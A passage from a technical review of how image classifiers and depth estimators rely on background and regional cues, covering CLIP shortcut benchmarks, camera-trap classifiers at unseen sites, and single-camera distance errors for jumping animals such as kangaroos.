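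They ran the same procedure on the two older tests. In the table, the middle column of scores is for a version that picks the region where five CLIP models are least uncertain. The last column is for a version that picks the region where CLIP gives the correct answer the highest probability. That version can't be used in the field because it requires knowing the correct answer, but it shows what good masks could achieve.

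| Test | What it measures | Whole picture | Region chosen without the answer | Region chosen with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine classes, random backgrounds | Accuracy | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| Waterbirds | Accuracy on the worst pairing | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| CounterAnimal | Gap between common and uncommon | 15.0 points | 8.8 points | 8.5 points |

On Waterbirds, where only the background changes, removing it nearly solves the problem once the right region is known. On CounterAnimal, cropping out the background narrows the gap by 6.5 points, but more than half of it remains. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the uncommon photographs are harder in themselves, by about 8 to 10 points. The 6.5-point reduction may not all be due to the background, since cropping also enlarges the animal.

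*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) gives the background an even smaller role. Its method groups similar patches of a picture, blocks CLIP's access to one group at a time, and measures how far the match with the caption falls. An error counted as background-driven if the patches that mattered most lay mainly outside the animal. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the common photographs and 46.6% of the uncommon ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Only 6.23% and 7.26% of those mistakes were background-driven, or 2.0% and 3.4% of all the photographs in each group, so they account for about 1.4 points of the gap. Far more of the mistakes were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

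This estimate is probably too low. Suppose a cat's spots narrow the model's choice to jaguar or cheetah, and the grass behind the cat then leads the model to pick the wrong one. The patches that mattered most would be on the cat, so the method would attribute the error to the animal. The two studies agree, though, that CounterAnimal's raw gap overstates the effect of the background.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted natural photographs by how strongly a misleading cue was present and measured the difference in accuracy between the two ends of each ranking. Models tended to struggle with the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. This could be because the models rely on the same cues or because some photographs are hard for every model, and comparing many models doesn't show which.

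### Newer edits and tests

Agarwal's group also built a replacement for CounterAnimal. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes, some of which aren't animals, and used an image-editing model to put each object into 20 kinds of scene, from beaches to kitchens. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. Three classes were almost unaffected and three lost more than 50 points, so an average over species could hide serious failures on a few species.

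In the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* (2026), people rated how well the edits preserved the main object at 4.86 out of 5. This answers the worry that editing damaged the animals, but the new scenes may still look artificial to CLIP. The 23.8 points come from comparing edited pictures with originals, without a same-class set like Xiao's. Most of the ImageNet-trained network's loss in Xiao's experiment came from the pasting, so the 23.8 points are best read as the combined effect of the new scenes and the editing.

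Experimenters can also leave the animal in place and alter only the background. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) added random noise to the backgrounds of loggerhead turtle photographs. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 73.8 points from 96.9%, and a CLIP model's fell by 53.8 points from 84.6%. This method avoids cut-out edges, but noise is unnatural too, and some of the loss may be due to a general weakness to noise. The turtles were chosen to illustrate a known background cue, so these figures don't describe animals in general.

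*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) turns CounterAnimal into pairs of similar animals, such as ptarmigan and prairie chicken. In training, for example, one always appears on snow and the other on grass, while most test images swap the backgrounds. This is a harsher version of Waterbirds with unedited photographs, and it matches the extreme case in which a cue is perfectly reliable in the training region but points to the wrong animal elsewhere. *SwordBench* (2026) also uses CounterAnimal, to test methods for adjusting a model's internal representation of an image. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that recognition declines steadily with semantic distance, roughly how unrelated an object is to its surroundings. Its controls show the object on black, on white, or on noise with a similar balance of coarse and fine detail to a natural scene. These controls help separate the harm done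 by a misleading background from the loss of a helpful one.

The 2025 scores above are for CLIP models, a design from 2021. They show that models can still rely on background cues after training on hundreds of millions of pictures, but they are a poor guide to how the strongest general-purpose models of 2026 would do.

### Heat maps of camera-trap classifiers

All of these tests use photographs that people took and chose, whereas in camera-trap images the animal is often small, blurred or partly out of the frame.

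Researchers commonly study what a camera-trap classifier uses with a heat map, which marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the answer. One method, Grad-CAM, takes the features in the network's last image layer, weights each by how strongly it raises the score for the chosen species, and lays the result over the picture. Miao, Gaynor and colleagues (2019), in *Insights and approaches using deep learning to classify wildlife*, applied Grad-CAM to a network trained on images of 20 species from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. The maps often highlighted features a person would use, such as the faces and tails of baboons and the white stripes of nyala, a kind of antelope.

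For each species, they then found the five units in the network whose responses carried the most information about it, and inspected the image patches that triggered each unit most strongly. The top unit for porcupines responded to palms, and the second to quills. For reedbuck, another antelope, the fourth unit responded to nearly identical patches of background, because a single camera had taken many of the reedbuck pictures. A second network with a different design also picked out palms for porcupines.

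These results show that palms appeared with porcupines in the training images and that the network had learned to detect palms. The network might still recognize a porcupine by its quills when no palms are nearby. Miao and colleagues didn't remove the palms from pictures of porcupines or add them to pictures of other species, which would have tested this. They also split their images into training and test sets at random, so accuracy on the test images doesn't measure how well the network performs where the palms are missing.

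Another limit of heat maps is that they show which pixels matter but not what information the network uses from them. A bright patch around an animal's feet could mean that the network uses the hooves, the grass between the legs, or the contact with the ground. Different methods also produce different maps for the same model. Agarwal and colleagues compared methods by gradually replacing the highest-ranked pixels with noise and measuring how quickly CLIP's accuracy fell. Their own method scored 0.18, the next best 0.25 and Grad-CAM 0.34, where lower is better. A map that looks sensible may therefore miss much of what the model uses. Even a perfect map of one picture couldn't show whether a cue is regional, because that depends on pictures from other regions.

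### Editing camera-trap images

In *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection*, Moallem, Pathirage and colleagues (2020) tested a suspected background cue by removing it from the images, which heat maps don't do. Their cameras in Texas pointed at small water fountains that attracted wildlife. Networks trained on camera-trap images from other places, including the Serengeti, detected an animal in nearly every empty picture. The researchers suspected the fountain was the cause, so they used an image-editing network to paint it out, and the classifiers began labeling the pictures as empty.

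Because the edit targeted one object, it identifies the cause much more closely than a low accuracy score could, and a developer could run the same check before release. Moallem and colleagues don't report how many answers changed, and the edit doesn't show which property of the fountain mattered. In the images used to train the networks, a compact shape standing out from the ground may have nearly always been an animal. If so, the networks learned a regional cue that failed at a site with a fountain in every picture.

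Training on the Texas images didn't fix the problem at first. The first models, trained on a random sample, were so sensitive to backgrounds and moving shadows that they too produced mostly false alarms. The team then chose empty pictures spread evenly through the day, so that the training set included each site's shadows without animals. The new daytime model correctly classified 96% of empty pictures, though the test pictures came from the same three sites as the training pictures.

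Removing the whole background has had less success. Beery and colleagues noted in 2018 that an earlier study had raised accuracy by giving its classifier outlines of the animals, but that nobody had tested this at unseen sites. Vyskočil and Picek tested it there in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2024), using Beery's images from the American Southwest. Cropping to the animal greatly improved accuracy at unseen sites. They then trained three more classifiers on crops from which a segmentation model had erased the remaining background.

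Two of the three models trained with the background erased did worse at unseen sites than the versions trained on plain crops, by 4.4 and 2.7 points, and the third did 0.5 points better. The gap between seen and unseen sites averaged 13.3 points with plain crops and 13.8 with the background erased. The background left inside a crop may therefore contribute little to the gap. But the segmentation model began to fail on infrared pictures and small animals, so it may have erased parts of the animals and hidden a benefit of removing the background. Even a perfect mask would leave some differences between sites, because the camera's viewing angle and the tint of its flash still affect the animal's pixels.

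## Controlled experiments on vehicle perception: distance from the ground and unfamiliar animals

A misleading background can make a camera-trap classifier name the wrong species. A car's software must also estimate how far away the animal is. A single camera doesn't measure distance, so the software relies on cues in the image, such as how high the animal's feet appear in it.

### Working out distance from the feet

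Suppose a camera at height h looks straight ahead over flat ground. A point on the ground at distance Z is h below the camera's line of sight. If f is the focal length in pixels, the point appears d pixels below the horizon, where d/f = h/Z by similar triangles. The distance is therefore

Z = f h / d.

With a camera height of 1.4 m and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the feet of an animal 30 m away appear 46.7 pixels below the horizon.

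If the animal jumps and its feet are a metres above the ground, they are only h − a below the line of sight, so they appear f(h − a)/Z pixels below the horizon. Software that assumes the feet are on the ground puts this value into the formula and gets

estimated distance = Z h / (h − a).

| Height of feet | Pixels below horizon | Estimated distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 46.7 | 30 m | 30 m |
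| 0.2 m | 40.0 | 35 m | 30 m |
| 0.4 m | 33.3 | 42 m | 30 m |
| 0.8 m | 20.0 | 70 m | 30 m |
| 1.2 m | 6.7 | 210 m | 30 m |

When the animal lands, the estimate returns to 30 m. Raised feet always make the animal seem farther away than it is. The error also depends on the camera's height. For a truck with its camera at 2.5 m, raising the feet by 0.8 m increases the estimate from 30 m to 44 m.

The effect on estimated speed is worse. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards an animal that jumps across its path, lifting its feet 0.8 m off the ground. The animal takes about 0.4 seconds to rise and another 0.4 to fall. The true distance is 38 m at take-off, 30 m at the top of the jump and 22 m at landing, but the estimated distances are 38, 70 and 22 m. The animal therefore seems to retreat at an average of 80 m/s and then approach at 120 m/s. Gilboy's article about Volvo's Australian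 tests, *Volvo's Self-Driving Cars Can't Understand Kangaroos*, describes the same pattern.

Time to collision is distance divided by closing speed. During the rise the animal seems to be moving away, so the software predicts no collision. At landing the true time is 1.1 seconds, but the software calculates 0.18 seconds from the apparent speed of the fall. A system that relied on these estimates could ignore the animal and then brake far too hard. Averaging the speed from take-off to landing would give the correct value, but the car travels 16 m in that time.

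The rule also fails on slopes. If the road ahead of a level car climbs by 0.8 m over 30 m, a gradient of under 3%, an animal standing 30 m away also appears to be 70 m away. If the road drops by 0.8 m, the estimate is 19 m. If braking tips the camera down by one degree and the software doesn't correct for this, the estimate for the same animal on a flat road is 48 m. Hills and hard braking occur in every country, so a wrong distance estimate on an Australian road doesn't by itself show that hopping caused the error.

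The main alternative is apparent size. An object of true height H that is s pixels tall in the picture is at distance f H / s, and jumping doesn't change this. But the software has to know H. If it assumes that a 1 m animal is 2 m tall, it will place the animal twice as far away as it is. Apparent size can also be a regional cue, because the right value of H depends on which animals live nearby. Cars vary less in size, and *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) uses lettering whose size is fixed by law, but animals have no comparable feature of standard size.

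### Vertical position or apparent size

A depth network estimates the distance to every pixel in an image. Its developers don't give it either formula, so finding out which cue it uses takes an experiment. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested four networks on KITTI, a set of recordings from a car driving in Germany. They cut out objects, mostly cars, and pasted them into free spaces in other KITTI images at one to three times their original distance. In a control set, both the size and the vertical position of the object changed with distance, as they would in a real picture. In the other two sets, only the size or only the vertical position changed.

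| What changed with distance | Result |
|---|---|
| Position and size | Three networks followed the true distance and one overestimated it |
| Position only | All four roughly followed the distance, three slightly overestimating it and one underestimating it |
| Size only | None of the four registered any change in distance |

The control images also contained pasted objects, so pasting can't explain the difference. The position-only images are close to what a camera records when an animal jumps, because the object rises in the picture without shrinking. The networks estimated that the object was farther away, as the formula predicts. However, the pasted cars still seemed to touch the road, whereas a jumping animal leaves its shadow on the ground below. Van Dijk and de Croon didn't test that case.

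One of the networks, MonoDepth, learned from pairs of images taken by two cameras. These pairs contain accurate information about distance, but the network still relied on vertical position. Van Dijk and de Croon suggest this is likely because the training images varied too little or because convolutional networks handle changes in an object's position better than changes in its size.

The researchers also tested whether the networks corrected for the camera's tilt. In unedited images, MonoDepth's estimate of the horizon moved by only 0.6 pixels for each pixel the real horizon moved. They then cropped images at different heights to imitate a tilt of up to two or three degrees. All four networks underestimated the shift, and their estimated distances to obstacles changed as a result.

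When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a dog and a fridge onto the road, neither of which was in the training set, MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road in their place. A network that uses ground contact should work for unfamiliar animals, because it doesn't need to recognize an object. To find out why MonoDepth failed, the researchers removed parts of a car until the network no longer detected it. The sides and bottom edge mattered, but the middle made little difference. A black bottom edge at least 13 pixels thick gave a distance within 10% of that for a realistic object, while a white edge didn't work. Cars in KITTI nearly always have a dark shadow underneath. When the researchers added a black shadow below the dog and the fridge, the network detected both, though it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors.

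The dark edge is thus a second cue that could fail for animals. A long-legged kangaroo casts a different shadow from a car, and when it jumps, its shadow separates from its body. The cue also depends on light. *Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) reports that its own method and other leading ones couldn't accurately detect vehicles at night, and suggests this was because shadows were missing.

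### Newer depth models

In *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, Mortimer and Wünsche (2023) repeated the experiments on DPT, a newer kind of network called a transformer. DPT still used the ground contact point, though less than MonoDepth did, and changing an object's size alone still had no effect on its depth estimates. It detected unusual objects such as the fridge with or without a shadow. DPT had been trained on a much broader set of images before its fine-tuning on KITTI, so either the data or the design could explain the improvement.

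Some developers deliberately build in the ground cue. *From-Ground-To-Objects* (2023) describes a training rule that pushes a network to give an object the same depth as the area at its base. The rule can cause errors when another object hides the base. It would also work badly for a jumping animal, because the road that appears just below its feet in the image is farther away than the animal.

In *GVDepth*, Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2024) compared vertical position with apparent size as cues to distance and found good reason to keep vertical position. They trained networks on one driving dataset and tested them on others with different cameras. One version used object size and corrected for focal length. Another used vertical position and corrected for focal length and the camera's height and tilt. A third combined the two, and a fourth was a plain network without these corrections.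 The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true distance.

| Trained on | Tested on | Plain network | Size | Position | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Waymo | 31.6% | 19.1% | 13.4% | 14.3% |
| KITTI | Argoverse | 46.3% | 10.5% | 14.7% | 10.5% |
| Waymo | KITTI | 18.3% | 18.2% | 8.3% | 10.9% |
| DDAD | KITTI | 59.4% | 12.5% | 22.2% | 12.3% |

Vertical position generally transferred better than size once the network was given the camera's setup. But these are all driving datasets, in which almost everything stands on the ground. A developer who chose a model based on these results would have good reason to use vertical position, but wouldn't learn that it can give the wrong distance for a kangaroo in mid-hop.

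Combining the cues could reduce the error. The third version gives more weight to the estimate with the lower predicted uncertainty. For an animal in mid-jump at 30 m, size might give 30 m and position 70 m. If the two are equally uncertain, the combined estimate is 50 m, and if position is four times as uncertain, it is 38 m. In one test image, the network predicted much higher uncertainty for the position estimate of a car with no visible contact with the ground. For this to help with a jumping animal, the network would have to detect that the animal's feet had left the ground.

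Changing the camera's height also tests for this dependence, because it moves objects up or down in the picture without changing their distance. *CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) did this in a driving simulator with GUP Net, a network that draws three-dimensional boxes around cars. GUP Net's detection score fell from 53.8% to 7.2% when the camera was 0.76 m higher than in training, and to 9.5% when it was 0.70 m lower. Supplying the correct distances raised the scores to 39.0% and 34.8%, so errors in estimating distance caused much of the drop.

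Cars appeared lower in the picture with the higher camera, and the network underestimated their distance. Estimates from the ground formula tended to be too large, so Kumar and colleagues averaged the two, which improved performance at new camera heights by more than 45%. Averaging wouldn't correct the error for a jumping animal, because an animal in mid-air appears higher in the picture, which makes both estimates too large.

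Existing evidence doesn't show whether recent general-purpose depth models rely on an object's apparent size or on where it meets the ground. In *Zoom In, Scale Out*, Noor and Arifin (2026) cropped photographs and enlarged the crops, which should leave every distance unchanged. At a zoom of three, Depth Anything V2's distance estimates fell to about 0.35 of their original values. Noor and Arifin conclude that the model relies mainly on apparent size. But enlarging a road scene threefold also triples how far an object's feet appear below the horizon, so a model that used only ground contact would make almost the same error. Moving an object up the picture without changing its size would show which cue the model uses.

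These models also make large errors in ordinary scenes. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 designs on 4,406 everyday images, running some designs both with and without the camera's true settings. They counted an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels had a distance within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. The lowest failure rate was 7.7%. In 78.8% of all failures, the shape of the scene was right and only its overall scale was wrong, so one known length would have corrected it. A known length wouldn't correct a jump, which puts one animal in the wrong place while the rest of the scene is right.

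### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, show a clearer dependence on vertical position. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) sorted test questions by whether the farther of two objects appeared higher in the photograph. In one benchmark, the farther object appeared higher in 81% of the questions and lower in 11%. A large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, answered 73.3% of questions correctly when the farther object was higher and 41.7% when it was lower.

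Photographs in the second group might be harder for other reasons, so Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, also used computer-generated scenes in which they could set distance, size and vertical position separately. All eleven models tested did worse when size or vertical position was misleading, and vertical position had the larger effect in eight. When vertical position was misleading, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the nearer object only 42.8% of the time, although a simple classifier could recover the correct order from the model's internal features 99.0% of the time.

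That gap limits what researchers can learn from inspecting a model's features. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) found information about the horizon, object size and other depth cues in the features of many vision models. Zou and Marttinen's result shows that a model can contain the right information and still base its answer on something else.

Stronger models have the same weakness. Dan (2026) found in *CueClash* that Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were 10 to 22 points less accurate on photographs in which the lower object was farther away. Dan also had them judge statements about computer-generated scenes. When they were given the objects' ground coordinates and a definition of each spatial relation instead of a picture, they judged 99 to 100% of the statements correctly, so their errors came mainly from misreading the layout in the picture.

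### Sensors that measure distance

Stereo cameras, radar and lidar don't need the ground to measure distance. A stereo system compares the animal's position in two images taken side by side. The position differs by fB/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and Z is the distance to the animal. For cameras 0.3 m apart with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the difference is 10 pixels at 30 m, whether the animal is standing or jumping. A one-pixel matching error changes the estimate by about 3 m, compared with the 40 m error from the jump.

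Lidar sends out pulses of light and times their return, which takes 0.2 microseconds for an object 30 m away. Radar does much the same with radio waves, and can also measure closing speed directly because motion towards the car raises the frequency of the returning wave. With either sensor, a jumping animal therefore doesn't falsely appear to move away and then back, as it can with a single camera.

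None of these measurements identifies the object. *RRPN* (2019) describes a system that uses radar to find where objects might be and an image network to classify them. Volvo's owner information, *Detection of surroundings and traffic*, says that radar measures distance and some aspects of movement, while the front camera helps to identify objects. It warns that the car may act only if it identifies an obstacle accurately, and lists the size and speed of animals among the limits. A car could therefore measure the distance to a kangaroo correctly and still fail to brake because its classifier doesn't recognise the animal.

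Braking for any large solid object would avoid this problem, but the system would then need another way to rule out harmless radar reflections, such as those from signs and bridges.

### Detectors for roadside animals

Researchers have mostly built roadside detectors for the animals of one region. Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi (2018) had too few labelled pictures of kangaroos in traffic, so for *Effective Vehicle-Based Kangaroo Detection for Collision Warning Systems Using Region-Based Convolutional Networks* they generated 17,000 artificial depth images, in which each pixel holds a distance instead of a colour. Their detector reached an average precision of 92% on artificial test images. Because the training and test images came from the same generator, this result is closer to a test at sites the detector was trained on than to a test on a real road. The distances in the artificial images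 are also correct by construction, so the result can't show how well a single-camera system would locate a kangaroo in mid-jump.

*Spot-the-Camel* (2023) addresses collisions with camels in the Middle East and North Africa. *Computer Vision based Animal Collision Avoidance Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) is meant for Indian roads, but its detector has only nine animal classes: cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra and giraffe. Zebras and giraffes don't roam India, and the detector has no class for deer or water buffalo, which do. It might label a buffalo as a cow, which would be good enough for braking, or miss it altogether. Accuracy on the nine classes doesn't show which will happen.

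Thermal cameras make a detector less dependent on daylight. *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles* (2025) reports a detection accuracy of 88–92% in difficult conditions where ordinary cameras achieved less than 60%. But the contrast between a warm body and cooler surroundings can also vary by region. It should be weaker on a hot desert road, where the ground can be as warm as a camel.

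To test how a detector handles unfamiliar species, a developer could train it on deer, cattle and camels, then test it on kangaroos. The test should record detection and identification separately, since a car can brake for an animal it has misidentified. Van Dijk and de Croon did a simple version of the detection test by pasting a dog into an image, and showed that a network could miss an unfamiliar animal in plain view.

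Track tests could check the whole system, from sensor to brakes, but standard tests of automatic braking use targets that represent cars, motorcycles, pedestrians and cyclists. Good results with those targets are little evidence of how a system would respond to animals. A moose dummy that stayed on the ground wouldn't reveal whether the system depends on ground contact to estimate distance. To find out, testers would have to move the same dummy toward the car's path once on the ground and once with its feet raised, and record the car's distance estimates. In the example above, a system that relied on the ground formula would estimate 70 m for the raised dummy, and one that relied on radar would estimate 30 m.

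## Camera-trap tests at unseen sites in the same region

Ecologists can't change one thing about a wild animal and keep everything else the same, as testers on a track can, but they can stay in one region and change only the camera site. Cameras in the same region record mostly the same species in similar landscapes, so any loss of accuracy at a new site comes from more local differences, such as the view, the light and which animals use that trail.

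### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

Beery and colleagues designed their 2018 study around this comparison. By their account, no earlier camera-trap study had reported results at sites outside its training set. The 20 sites supplied 57,868 images, each showing either no animal or one of 15 kinds. Some kinds were single species, such as coyote, and others were groups, such as birds. At least three online workers drew boxes around the animals in each image.

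They split the images by site and day, which gave 13,553 training images and 15,827 test images from the ten seen sites, and 23,275 test images from the nine unseen ones. They left out the empty images and trained Inception-v3, a standard image network, once on whole images and once on crops of the animals.

Because the pictures came in bursts, the researchers scored the results in three ways. The first scores each frame separately. The second counts a burst as correct if the network's most confident answer across the frames is correct. The third and most generous counts a burst as correct if the network got any frame right, although picking out that frame in practice would require already knowing the answer.

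| Input | Scoring | Error at seen sites | Error at unseen sites | Difference | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images | Single frames | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 points | 115% |
| Whole images | Most confident frame | 17.7% | 34.53% | 16.8 points | 95% |
| Whole images | Any frame | 14.92% | 28.69% | 13.8 points | 92% |
| Crops | Single frames | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 points | 140% |
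| Crops | Most confident frame | 7.06% | 15.77% | 8.7 points | 123% |
| Crops | Any frame | 5.52% | 12.06% | 6.5 points | 118% |

The errors reported for unseen sites may be slightly too low. Beery and colleagues saved each network at two points in training, when it did best on held-out pictures from the seen sites and when it did best at the site they used for tuning. The unseen-site results therefore benefited from labelled pictures of a site outside the training set, which a user may not have.

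They also plotted each species' error against its number of training examples and fitted lines to the points. By this fit, a species needed about 10,000 training examples, 20 times as many, to bring error at unseen sites as low as 500 examples brought it at seen sites. This figure is rough because the lines accounted, on average, for only about a quarter of the variation, and a training set of 13,553 images can hardly have contained 10,000 examples of more than one species. The extra examples would also have come from the same ten sites, so the figure doesn't show how many pictures a developer would need from new sites.

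Detection accuracy fell much less at unseen sites. Beery and colleagues scored their detector by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Average precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, averaged over cut-offs that find more and more of the animals, and mAP is its mean over the classes. On single frames, mAP fell from about 77 at seen sites to about 71 at unseen ones. When they used only the most confident box in each burst, mAP was about 85 at both, differing by less than one point.

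The detector still made many mistakes. At the setting where it found 95% of the animals, only 1% of its boxes were correct.

### Whether backgrounds explain the gap

The usual explanation for the accuracy gap between seen and unseen sites is that the classifier learned the backgrounds at the seen sites. Cropping the images looks like a good test of this, because it removes most of the background and so should shrink the gap if the background caused it.

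Whether cropping narrowed the gap between seen and unseen sites depends on the measure. It cut the difference in error rates from 22.0 percentage points to 11.4. In relative terms the gap grew, with an error rate 115% higher at unseen sites for whole images and 140% higher for crops. The odds of an error (wrong answers divided by right ones) were 3.0 times as high at unseen sites for whole images and 2.7 times as high for crops. By the last two measures, cropping improved the classifier everywhere but did little about the particular problem at unseen sites. Cropping also enlarges the animal, which should help at any site.

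The remaining gap didn't shrink when Vyskočil and Picek later erased the background left inside crops of the same dataset, so that background may not explain it. Xiao and colleagues measured the effect of backgrounds in ordinary photographs by swapping them. Beery and colleagues never put an animal from one site onto the background of another, so their results fit the usual explanation but don't establish it.

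Combining the frames in a burst helps when the difficulty is in a single frame, such as a blurred head or an animal leaving the picture. This seems to have been the detector's problem, since combining frames almost closed its gap. The classifier's error on crops still more than doubled at unseen sites, and it got every frame wrong in 12% of bursts there. Whatever caused those errors usually lasted for the whole burst, so it could have been the background, but also the lighting, the camera's angle or the animal itself. In one failure that Beery and colleagues show, the network labelled a bobcat "cat" in all three frames, with an average confidence of 0.82. In another, it labelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose "raccoon".

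Beery and colleagues thought a different species mix was unlikely to explain the gap, because the overall mix was similar at seen and unseen sites. But the mix varied from site to site, which the overall figures don't show. Suppose one seen camera records nine coyotes for every bobcat and another records nine bobcats for every coyote. Together they record equal numbers of each, and the unseen cameras may do the same. A classifier can then be right 90% of the time at the seen cameras by recognising the view and ignoring the animal's pixels, but recognising those views doesn't help it at an unseen camera.

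The seen-site test was also very easy. Training and test days alternated, so the training set included pictures from the day before or after each test picture, with the same vegetation and, presumably, often the same resident animals. Some of the gap may therefore come from unusually low error at seen sites.

### Methods for removing site cues

With only nine test sites, one or two unusual cameras could have shifted the results. The iWildCam task in *WILDS* has 182 species classes and many more cameras. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set has 129,809 images from 243 cameras. One test set has 8,154 images from the same cameras, and the other has 42,791 images from 48 other cameras.

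*WILDS* compares ordinary training with four other methods. Invariant risk minimisation and group DRO treat each camera as a separate environment or group. CORAL penalises differences between cameras in the network's average feature values and in how those features vary together. Reweighting gives every species equal weight in training and uses no camera labels.

| Training method | Macro-F1, seen | Macro-F1, unseen | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen |
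|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.0 | 31.0 | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| CORAL | 43.5 | 32.8 | 73.7% | 73.3% |
| Reweighting by species | 42.2 | 26.2 | 70.8% | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | 37.5 | 23.9 | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 22.4 | 15.1 | 59.9% | 59.8% |

Only CORAL did better than ordinary training at unseen cameras. It gained 1.8 points of macro-F1, while repeated runs of ordinary training varied by about 1.3 points. CORAL also suits camera traps poorly because it tries to make features alike across sites. A site with mostly deer and a site with mostly raccoons should produce different features, and making them alike may discard information about the species.

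Invariant risk minimisation had the smallest gap in macro-F1, but only because it did badly at both kinds of camera. *WILDS* suggests that the usual way of calculating its penalty is biased when some cameras have few images. If so, the result is weak evidence on whether searching for stable cues could work with a better calculation.

These scores date from 2021 and come from standard networks that received whole images, because *WILDS* deliberately left out the animal detector that competition entrants normally used. They allow a fair comparison of the training methods but are a poor guide to what a current model would score on the same cameras.

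Labelling errors may have added to the problem. *Accuracy on the Line* reports that annotators labelled each motion event as a whole, which introduced errors into the labels of single images. A frame taken after a coyote has left can still be labelled "coyote", and training on it teaches the network to link that camera's background with coyotes. Beery and colleagues avoided this by having workers mark the animals in every frame.

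### Why the size of the gap varies

In the table above, macro-F1 with ordinary training is 16 points lower at unseen cameras, but accuracy is only 4 points lower. Accuracy depends mostly on common animals and empty frames, while macro-F1 counts every class equally, so the loss seems to fall mainly on rarer species. However, the two test sets contain somewhat different species, which also affects macro-F1.

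Results also depend on which cameras are held out. *WILDS* has another group of unseen cameras for tuning, also chosen at random. At these cameras, ordinary training reached an accuracy of 62.7%, 8.9 points lower than at the unseen test cameras, but a macro-F1 of 37.4, 6.4 points higher. *WILDS* attributes part of the difference in accuracy to the smaller share of empty images in the tuning group.

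In *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020) found the opposite pattern, a large fall in accuracy and a small one in F1. They trained six networks on 47,279 images from 36 sites in Alberta's parks, with 55 classes of animals and human activity. Fergus cites their best network, whose accuracy fell from 95.6% to 68.7% at unseen sites, while its F1 score fell only from 0.794 to 0.698. Most of the classes were rare, and the network already did poorly on many of them at seen sites, which may explain why F1 fell less. It correctly identified 97% of the test images for classes with more than 1,000 training images, but only 75% on average for classes with fewer than 500.

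The 27-point fall in accuracy probably overstates the effect of a new site, because the test at seen sites was too easy. Each trigger produced five images, taken one second apart, and Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned 90% of all images to training. For a given test image, the chance that none of the other four from the same trigger ended up in training is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, so nearly every test image had a near-copy in the training set.

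The unseen-site test was harder for a reason unrelated to misleading cues. Some species, such as the Canada goose, appeared at only a few sites. If all of those sites were in the test group, the network had never trained on the species and couldn't name it. To reduce the effect of any one choice of test sites, Schneider and colleagues divided the sites into five groups and tested on each group in turn. The standard deviation in accuracy between groups was 5.7 points.

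Schneider and colleagues contrast their result with that of Tabak and colleagues, whose network, trained on 3.7 million North American images, was right 81.8% of the time at an unseen location. They suggest that the larger training set included more backgrounds. But Tabak's test covered four species of hoofed animal at a single location, so it may have been easier.

### New cameras and new habitats

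A camera at a new site may also be in a different habitat. Norman, Bischoff and colleagues (2023), in *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat*, separated the effect of a new site from that of a new habitat. They used images from Malaysian Borneo, where logging has left forest in very different states. Ecologists had already rated the camera locations on a five-step scale, from undisturbed forest through disturbed and heavily disturbed forest to scrub and open ground.

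Norman and colleagues' design avoids several of the problems in the Alberta study. They kept all images from the same burst together, in either the training set or the test set. When they tested at new cameras, they used only the 14 classes that at least two cameras had recorded in every habitat, so every class in the test set also appeared in training. They also kept the number of training images the same regardless of how many habitats the images came from.

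Networks trained on one habitat had an average F1 score of about 0.76 on new bursts of images from the same cameras, 0.32 at new cameras in the same habitat, and 0.27 at new cameras in a different habitat. The first score comes from a slightly different selection of images, so the comparison is approximate, but changing the camera clearly lowered the score far more than changing the habitat did. What the networks had learned was mostly specific to individual cameras. A developer who tests a model in the right kind of forest, but only at cameras that supplied training images, would miss most of the drop in performance.

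Increasing the training set to four habitats, without adding images, raised the score at new cameras in the remaining habitat from 0.27 to 0.41, and at new cameras in the training habitats from 0.32 to 0.44. The second improvement can't come from having seen the test habitat, so part of the benefit may come from the larger number of cameras in a mixed training set.

Cropping helped even more. With crops, networks trained on one habitat scored 0.62 at new cameras in other habitats, and those trained on four scored 0.73. Networks trained on all five scored 0.87 at familiar cameras and 0.77 at new ones. Cropping shrank the gap between familiar and new cameras as well as the overall error, so this is stronger evidence than the American study provides that the background contributes to the gap.

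Cropping also enlarges the animal, which could matter a great deal because the network reduced every picture to 256 by 256 pixels. At that resolution, a distant mouse-deer in a whole image may cover too few pixels for anyone to identify. Small size can't be the full explanation, though, since networks given whole images still scored 0.76 at familiar cameras. If the animals were too small to recognise, those networks must have used something else in the picture, and the animals' small size would be one reason the networks relied on the background.

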